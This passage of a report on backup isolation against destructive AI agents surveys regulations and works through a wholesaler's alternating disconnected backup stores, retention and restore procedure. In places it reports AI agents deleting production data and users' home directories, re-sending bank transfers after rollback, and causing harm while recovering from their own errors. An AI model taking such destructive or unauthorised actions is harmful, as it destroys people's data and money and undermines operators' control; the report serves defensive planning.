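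The guideline would close this loophole if it also required that no account, token or device on the bank's ordinary network could reconnect or manage the store. Dell's vault would meet that condition if it had no jump host, and so would a tape on a shelf.

### From advice to an enforceable code

For most banks, the backup is still a recommendation. The HKMA's *Supervisory Approach on Cyber Risk Management* (2024), part of its manual for banks, only "promotes" adoption. Its *Good Practices for Addressing Vulnerabilities Related to Operational Resilience* (2026), published in April, reported that major banks had built the backup and were adding dedicated recovery environments, making copies more often and including restores in their incident drills.

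The HKMA also reported that it had seen no major cyber incident at a Hong Kong bank. The drills are therefore the main evidence that these backups work, but a drill that restores a healthy copy does not test whether somebody could have deleted it beforehand.

The rule is firmer for banks that the HKMA designates as operators of critical infrastructure. Under the HKMA's *Code of Practice* (2026), which took effect on 2 June, these banks should build the third backup for their critical systems. If a bank can justify why this is technically infeasible for a component, it must instead keep a copy that is "physically disconnected" from the critical system.

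The fallback is thus stricter about disconnection than the main requirement. A bank that uses the third backup may rely on a software gap, but a bank that cannot connect an old mainframe to it must keep a copy on a shelved tape or an unplugged drive. The stricter rule makes some sense because a simple copy may lack the locks, checks and drills that come with the full backup. A bank that cannot meet a requirement in the code, including this one, may use other controls with comparable results if it documents them, and an auditor judges whether they are reasonable.

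The code separately requires off-site backups, far enough away to escape a disaster at the main site. It does not require the disconnected copy to be off-site, so a bank could lose its disconnected copy in a fire and its off-site copy to an agent.

Breaking the code is not in itself an offence. If a bank breaches the underlying duties, the regulator can issue a written direction, and failing to comply with that direction is an offence.

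### The circular of 2 June 2026

On the day the code took effect, the HKMA wrote to all banks about attackers who use artificial intelligence. In its letters, the HKMA uses "AIs" to mean "authorized institutions", or banks, and "A.I." to mean artificial intelligence.

The HKMA's *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026) warned that the most advanced AI models can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws with no fix yet) on their own, which could make attacks faster and more frequent and reduce the human skill they need. It asked banks to review their defences, including those of their suppliers, and to prepare for successful break-ins. It also asked banks that had built the third backup to look for ways to improve it, and those that had decided against it to "revisit the decision".

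The circular covers criminals and other attackers who use AI from outside the bank, not the bank's own agents, which already have logins. A disconnected copy helps against both, but a review aimed at outsiders will tend to concentrate on patches, break-ins and suppliers. A bank could easily extend the review to the credentials its agents can read by trying each one on the backup's management system, ideally a test copy of it.

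The HKMA is also preparing a framework for testing how banks recover once an attacker is inside their systems, with a first trial at selected banks planned for late 2026. The same kind of test could start with an agent that has a valid login instead of a break-in.

### Sheltered Harbor

The US financial industry founded Sheltered Harbor in 2015 to maintain public confidence if an attack destroyed both a bank's critical systems and its backups. Every night, participants copy critical customer account data in a standard format to a vault that is encrypted, unchangeable and "completely separated from the institution's infrastructure, including all backups", according to the American Bankers Association's *Sheltered Harbor*. Each participant also chooses in advance a restoration platform that can read the vault and give customers access to their money while the bank rebuilds. This goes further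 than Hong Kong's survivable characteristic because it plans for the period when the bank's own systems are still down.

The separation can still be logical. In Dell's *A Key Milestone in the Protection of Critical Financial Data*, Sheltered Harbor's president calls Dell's vault "a solid option", although software opens and closes its link. Amazon's *AWS and Sheltered Harbor Partner to Help Financial Firms Protect Against Ransomware* (2024) reports that the two have also worked on a version for Amazon's cloud. Sheltered Harbor is an industry standard with certification, so its rules apply to the institutions that take part.

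### The European, US and Australian texts

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act is binding law for financial firms. Under Article 12, a firm that restores backups with its own systems must use systems that are "physically and logically segregated" from the source system. This "and" is stricter than Hong Kong's "and/or", but it applies to the machines used for restoring rather than the backups. A firm could meet this requirement and still keep its only backup on a connected server, where an agent could delete it. *DORA038*, from the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, EIOPA, gives a milder reading, in which the restoring systems must not be "directly connected with the main one".

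Article 9 is more relevant to agents. It requires firms to protect data from risks such as poor administration and human error, and a supervisor could use that duty to object to a backup that one mistaken command can erase. Firms must also design network connections that they can sever or segment instantly. FireBreak is one way to do that, but the article does not require hardware.

The *Ransomware Guide* from CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, advises organisations to "maintain offline, encrypted backups of critical data" and to test them regularly. Organisations should follow this advice as far as their resources allow.

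The US standards institute also describes the contents of its storage security guide, SP 800-209, as recommendations. The guide covers isolation and assurance that restores will work (NIST, 2020). A draft revision by Chandramouli and Hibbard, which was open for comment until 8 September 2026, recommends separate management systems for copies kept to protect against attacks.

Australia's Essential Eight is a set of basic security measures that the Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and security agency, has published with graded maturity levels since 2017. Its backup controls restrict accounts instead of connections. As reproduced by Microsoft, level 1 stops ordinary users from changing or deleting backups. Level 2 also stops privileged accounts other than backup administrators, and level 3 also stops backup administrators until the retention period ends.

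Level 2 would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if Railway's system had applied it to the agent's token. Stopping an agent that has a backup administrator's login requires level 3, and even that works only if the agent cannot shorten the retention period first. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) says organisations "should" implement the measures and may document exceptions, although other rules may make the measures compulsory for some organisations.

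CISA's guide is the only one of these texts that plainly recommends keeping every critical backup offline, but it is voluntary. The EU's act has the most legal force but does not specify whether the stored copy is connected.

| Text | What it asks for | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong guideline | Segregated copy, by software or physically | No for most banks; for designated banks, the HKMA can enforce it by direction |
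| Hong Kong code, fallback | Physically disconnected copy | Enforceable in the same way, with alternatives allowed |
| Sheltered Harbor | Segregated, unchangeable copy | On participants |
| EU act, Article 12 | Segregated systems for restoring | Yes, on financial firms |
| CISA's guide | Offline, encrypted copy | No |
| NIST SP 800-209, draft revision | Segregated copy with its own management system | No |
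| Essential Eight | Protected copy, which may stay online | Not by its own terms |

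## A worked example: two disconnected stores for one company

A company with two backup stores can back up every night and still keep one copy disconnected at all times by connecting the stores on alternate nights. This arrangement follows the advice in *Offline backups in an online world* (2019), in which James L, a researcher at the NCSC, wrote that companies should connect a backup only when necessary and never have all their backups connected at once, because the 3-2-1 rule does not require any copy to be offline.

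A hypothetical wholesaler of machine parts has 40 TB of data, of which 2 TB changes every day. Its AI agents update stock records, place orders with suppliers and run maintenance scripts, so they hold credentials for most of the production systems. A 10 Gb/s link leads to the two backup stores, A and B, in a locked room.

### How long each store is connected

At 01:00 every night, the wholesaler takes a snapshot of its data and copies the changes to one store. One day's changes take 8 × 2 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or 27 minutes, to copy. If each connection carried only one day's changes, each store would be connected for 27 minutes in every 48 hours, an exposure fraction of 0.9%.

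That figure is too low for most companies. A store that connects every second night must copy two days' changes each time. These come to 4 TB unless the second day's changes overwrite the first day's, as they might if the company rewrites the same database files every day. The rest of the example assumes the full 4 TB.

| Quantity | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Connection with one day's changes | 8 × 2 TB / 10 Gb/s | 27 min |
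| Connection with two days' changes | 8 × 4 TB / 10 Gb/s | 53 min |
| Exposure fraction of each store | 53 min / 48 h | 1.9% |
| Share of the time that either store is connected | 53 min / 24 h | 3.7% |
| Copying all 40 TB back | 8 × 40 TB / 10 Gb/s | 8 h 53 min |

Suppose an agent deletes the live data at 16:00 on Tuesday. Both stores are disconnected, and store A has the copy from 01:00 that morning, so the wholesaler loses 15 hours of work. If the agent instead deletes the data at 01:15 on Wednesday, while store B is connected, it may destroy store B as well. Store A still has Tuesday's copy, so the wholesaler loses 24 hours and 15 minutes of work. A single store connected from 01:00 to 01:27 every night would have been connected then too, and the same accident could have destroyed everything.

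### Who can connect a store

The cable from production passes through two switches in a row. The switch next to the stores has three positions (A, B and neither), so it cannot connect both stores at once. A clock in the locked room turns this switch. The clock has no network port, and production has no credential for it. Apart from the clock, only two named employees can connect a store, by turning the switch by hand.

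The other switch is a device like FireBreak, which monitoring software can use to cut the link when an alarm goes off. Anyone who finds its token may also be able to reconnect it. Wiring it in series with the clock's switch removes most of that danger, because data flows only when both are connected. Outside the access window, an agent with the token still could not reach a store.

During the window, the agent could reverse the cut. The clock's switch should therefore turn to "neither" as soon as it loses the signal from production, and stay there until an employee resets it. Without that rule, the clock would connect the other store the next night while the agent might still be active.

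Four events disconnect a store:

- The store finishes the copy.
- Ninety minutes pass, which is enough time for 6.75 TB.
- The monitoring software cuts the link.
- The store finds that the new copy is much smaller than the last one, for example by 5%.

After either of the last two, somebody has to reset the switch, so a false alarm at the weekend can stop backups for days. If one cuts the link at 01:10 on Saturday and nobody resets the switch until Monday morning, the next copy starts at 01:00 on Tuesday, when the newest complete copy is four days old. Copying four days' changes takes 1 hour 47 minutes, so the 90-minute limit would stop that copy too unless the employee who resets the switch also lengthens the next window.

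### Adding without deleting

While a store is connected, it accepts new files and rejects requests to change or delete old ones. James L recommends the same restriction for cloud backups. This is known as append-only mode, and the manuals of two free backup programs, BorgBackup and restic, describe how a store in this mode can still lose data.

BorgBackup accepts a delete request in append-only mode but only marks the data as deleted, according to its *Additional Notes*. It logs the time of each change, so an administrator who knows when the trouble started can return the store to its last state before that. But freeing space in normal mode permanently removes the marked data, so a scheduled clean-up job could complete an agent's deletion days later. The notes advise checking the data before any clean-up and blocking remote access while the store is in normal mode.

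A clean-up can also remove the wrong copies. restic's *Removing backup snapshots* describes a rule that keeps one copy for each of the last three weeks. If an attacker adds an empty copy to each week, dated slightly later than the real one, the next clean-up keeps the empty copies and removes the real ones. An agent could do something similar by accident if it emptied a folder and then ran the backup job again. Keeping copies for a fixed time, as the NCSC recommends, avoids this.

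The wholesaler's staff therefore remove old versions only while the store is disconnected, using a keyboard attached to it, and only after checking that newer copies are sound. The backup program should also be the only service the store offers to production systems. According to BorgBackup's documentation, an ordinary delete command still works on the files, so an agent that could log in to the store's operating system would bypass the restriction.

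### An agent that stays active for two days

James L writes that an incident cannot affect all the backups simultaneously if one is always offline. That is true, but an agent can reach them one after the other. Suppose that append-only mode fails on both stores, perhaps because staff made the same mistake in configuring each, and that the agent deletes whatever it can reach. The end of one access window and the start of the next are 23 hours 7 minutes apart. An agent that is active for *L* hours meets both stores with probability

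(*L* − 23.1) / 24

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

| How long the agent is active | Chance of losing a single store connected every night | Chance of losing both A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | 1.9% | 0% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 0% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 3.7% |
| 36 hours | 100% | 54% |
| 48 hours | 100% | 100% |

Alternating the stores protects the wholesaler only if somebody notices the damage within about a day. A faulty script that starts at 20:00 on Friday would destroy one store at 01:00 on Saturday and the other at 01:00 on Sunday, before anyone comes to work. The clock could skip the nights when the office is closed, but then the agents' weekend work would have no backup until Tuesday.

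A retention lock in a mode that nobody can override works however long the agent is active. The earlier illustrative figures were a 0.5% yearly chance that an actor tries to delete every copy and a 5% chance that the lock is in the wrong mode. With those figures, and if staff would set both locks the same way, locking each store cuts the yearly risk posed by an agent active for two days from 0.5% to 0.025%.

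A third copy that somebody connects by hand cuts it to 0.005%, even without locks, if that copy has the usual 1% chance of being lost for some other reason. The wholesaler can make this copy on tape. Every Friday at 09:00, an employee puts a cartridge in a drive attached to whichever store connected overnight. That store has disconnected by then, so the tape is never connected to the production network. Writing 40 TB at 400 MB per second takes 27 hours 47 minutes and ends on Saturday afternoon, before the store connects again at 01:00 on Sunday. The drive should eject the cartridge when it finishes, so that only a person can load it again. On Monday the employee takes it to another building, which gives the company its off-site copy. The tape can be more than eight days old when the company needs it, so it is a last resort.

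### How long to keep old versions

Isolation does not help once every version from before the damage has expired, so the wholesaler has to estimate how long damage might go unnoticed.

The best available figures are for intruders. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. In 2025, the median intruder had been inside the network for 14 days when the victim found out. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false pretences, and intruders using one family of malware stayed for nearly 400 days. Agents do not usually hide, and people notice an empty database within minutes, as Crane did. But wrong entries in a rarely used table could go unnoticed for as long as an intruder, and no comparable figures exist for such errors.

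Keeping versions for *n* days needs at most 40 + 2*n* terabytes per store.

| Versions kept for | Space per store, at most | Intrusions with that detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 68 TB | The median case |
| 60 days | 160 TB | |
| 122 days | 284 TB | The median espionage case |
| 400 days | 840 TB | The longest-lasting campaign mentioned |

The limit should exceed the expected delay by at least two days, because each store's copies are two days apart. Otherwise the clean-up can delete every good copy, as restic's manual describes. This would happen if the rule kept seven days of copies and the clean-up ran eight days after the last good one.

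The wholesaler chooses to keep 60 days of backups in each store and one weekly tape from each month for 13 months. The tapes cover long delays far more cheaply than 840 TB of disk, but they provide only monthly restore points. Each store has 200 TB of space, of which 40 TB is spare. An agent that rewrote most of the data every day could add up to 6.75 TB to a store per connection instead of the usual 4 TB, and would need about a month to fill the spare space.

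### Wrong data in both stores

Both stores also copy errors. In the earlier example of an agent that writes wrong prices for 20 days, both would still have copies from before the first error, because the wholesaler keeps 60 days of versions. But returning the whole company to that date would erase 20 days of orders. Staff should instead restore the old copy on a separate machine, take only the price table from it, and re-enter the genuine price changes since then. This takes more work than a full restore, and someone needs to know which tables the agent could write to. Staff could find this in a log of the agent's commands, stored where the agent cannot edit it.

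### The order of a restore

After the deletion at 16:00 on Tuesday, the staff should work in this order:

1. **Stop every agent and revoke its credentials.** Staff may not yet know which agent caused the damage, or which tokens it had found.
2. **Keep both stores disconnected.** Somebody turns the clock's switch to "neither" and locks it there, or store B will connect at 01:00.
3. **Build a clean environment.** This means wiped or new machines on a separate network, with new accounts and no agents.
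4. **Attach one store, read-only.** Staff choose store A because it has the newest copy, and leave store B alone until the company is running again.
5. **Check the data.** They compare the number of records with an older copy and open a sample of orders, invoices and stock entries.
6. **Restore.** Copying 40 TB takes 8 hours 53 minutes.
7. **Replace the credentials**, including those that came back with the restored data.
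8. **Reconnect** the users first, then the stores, and the agents last.

If the clean environment is ready at 20:00 and the checks take two hours, the copy ends at 06:53 on Wednesday, and the office can open on time. If the link or the disks run at only half the rated speed, the copy ends at 15:47, and the wholesaler loses most of a working day.

Many companies never do this calculation. Krebs on Security (2021) quotes Fabian Wosar, chief technology officer of the security company Emsisoft, on ransomware victims who found that downloading a couple of petabytes of backups would take three months. Others had encrypted their backups and kept the key on the network that the attackers encrypted. The wholesaler should keep its key, a list of what each store contains, and the printed instructions in the locked room. Dell also advises keeping the list of the vault's contents offline. In Dell's recovery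 tests, staff first restore the backup software with the catalogue for the chosen date.

### What the restore brings back

A restore returns the company's own records to 01:00 on Tuesday, but not those of its bank, suppliers and customers. If the agents paid 30 invoices between 01:00 and 16:00, the restored database lists all 30 as unpaid. An agent that starts work again on Wednesday morning with the instruction to pay whatever is due will pay those invoices a second time.

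Banks guard against double payment by rejecting a second request with the same reference number, but Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ACRFence* that agents can accidentally bypass this check. They had a coding agent make transfers through a simulated bank, then restored it to a checkpoint saved just before each transfer. In all ten trials, the agent sent another request with a new reference number, and the bank paid again. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. The test was small and used one mid-sized model, but any agent that writes a new reference for each request could do the same. Staff should therefore reconcile the restored records with the bank's and suppliers' before they restart any agent.

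Old credentials can come back in the same way. Zheng and colleagues describe single-use approvals that became valid again after a rollback. They also cite a report of used tokens reappearing in HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing passwords, after a restore from a snapshot. If the wholesaler's list of revoked tokens is in the restored database, the restore erases Tuesday afternoon's revocations, and the token that caused the damage works again. The staff therefore deal with credentials both before and after the restore.

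The instructions that led to the damage also need attention. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 35 of them, returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough to recover. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. An AI model classified the failures, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but a company that restarts an agent with the same task and the same access should expect the same mistake.

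### Undoing an agent's actions without a restore

A full restore is a slow way to correct one bad command, and researchers are working on faster methods. Several of these adapt a database technique that pairs each action with an opposite one, such as placing and cancelling an order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems: SagaLLM prepares the opposite actions in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure, while STRATUS has an "undo agent" that keeps a list of everything the other agents did. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent and its working environment to a checkpoint and gives the agent information about the failed attempt so it can try something else.

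These methods could save the wholesaler many nine-hour restores, but a deletion can't be reversed unless a copy of the data exists. An undo system's records are also normally online, where an agent may be able to delete them. Wang and colleagues compare eight recent systems and studies and report that none removes the need to reconcile changes that have already reached outside services.

There is little evidence that rollback works in practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-running agents, found only 27 with any way to roll back, and none that reported how often recovery from corrupted data succeeded. A company cannot yet derive a recovery time from this research, but it can calculate one for a disconnected store.

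People also disagree about what a good recovery looks like. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to choose between pairs of recovery plans. Agreement between two annotators judging the same pair was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, the annotators preferred quick, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. The wholesaler's managers should therefore decide beforehand when to repair a single table and when to restore everything, so that they don't have to settle it at 16:10 on Tuesday.

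### Why a person reconnects the stores

An agent could carry out most of the steps of a restore at any hour. But a store that an agent can connect has no hardware gap, and that is most dangerous during a recovery, because the cause of the damage may still be active.

Agents also make mistakes when they recover from their own errors. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, in which an agent's code had failed after making some of its changes. In 30 of 143 cases, what the agent did next caused harm, such as ordering a product twice or emptying a shopping cart that the user had filled earlier. The agent had fixed none of the 30 by the end of the run. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they put the rate at about 25%. More than half the cases came from one small model and most of the rest from 2024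 models, so the rate for today's best models may be much lower.

However, newer models still delete things by mistake. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 had wiped users' entire home directories in "a handful" of cases when it ran with full access and no sandbox.

Waiting for a person adds little to the recovery time. If an employee needs an hour to reach the locked room and the copying takes almost nine hours, the recovery is at most about 11% longer. Agents can still help in the clean environment, for example by comparing record counts through a read-only login. They should not handle the switch, the stores' logins or the decision that production is safe.

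### Testing the restore

The cheapest useful test of a backup is an automatic restore. At DataTalks.Club, alexeyondata now has a job that builds a new database from each night's backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a query on it. The job then stops the database but keeps it until the next night's is ready, so the company has a spare it can start quickly and pays only for its storage.

The wholesaler can likewise test every copy without exposing anything, because each store is disconnected for 47 hours 7 minutes between connections and a full test restore to a spare machine in the locked room takes 8 hours 53 minutes. Testing every copy means that somebody learns of a fault within about two days. With quarterly tests, a fault that appeared at a random time would go unnoticed for 45 days on average, and the 60 days of versions might barely cover it. The test should compare totals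 with the previous copy, since a query that only counts rows would pass a table full of wrong prices.

An automatic test does not involve the staff, so they should also practise the whole sequence at least once a year. Dell notes that discussing a recovery around a table helps clarify who does what but is less effective than a hands-on exercise. In at least one practice, the two employees who can turn the switch should be absent, so that the company finds out whether anyone else can get into the room.
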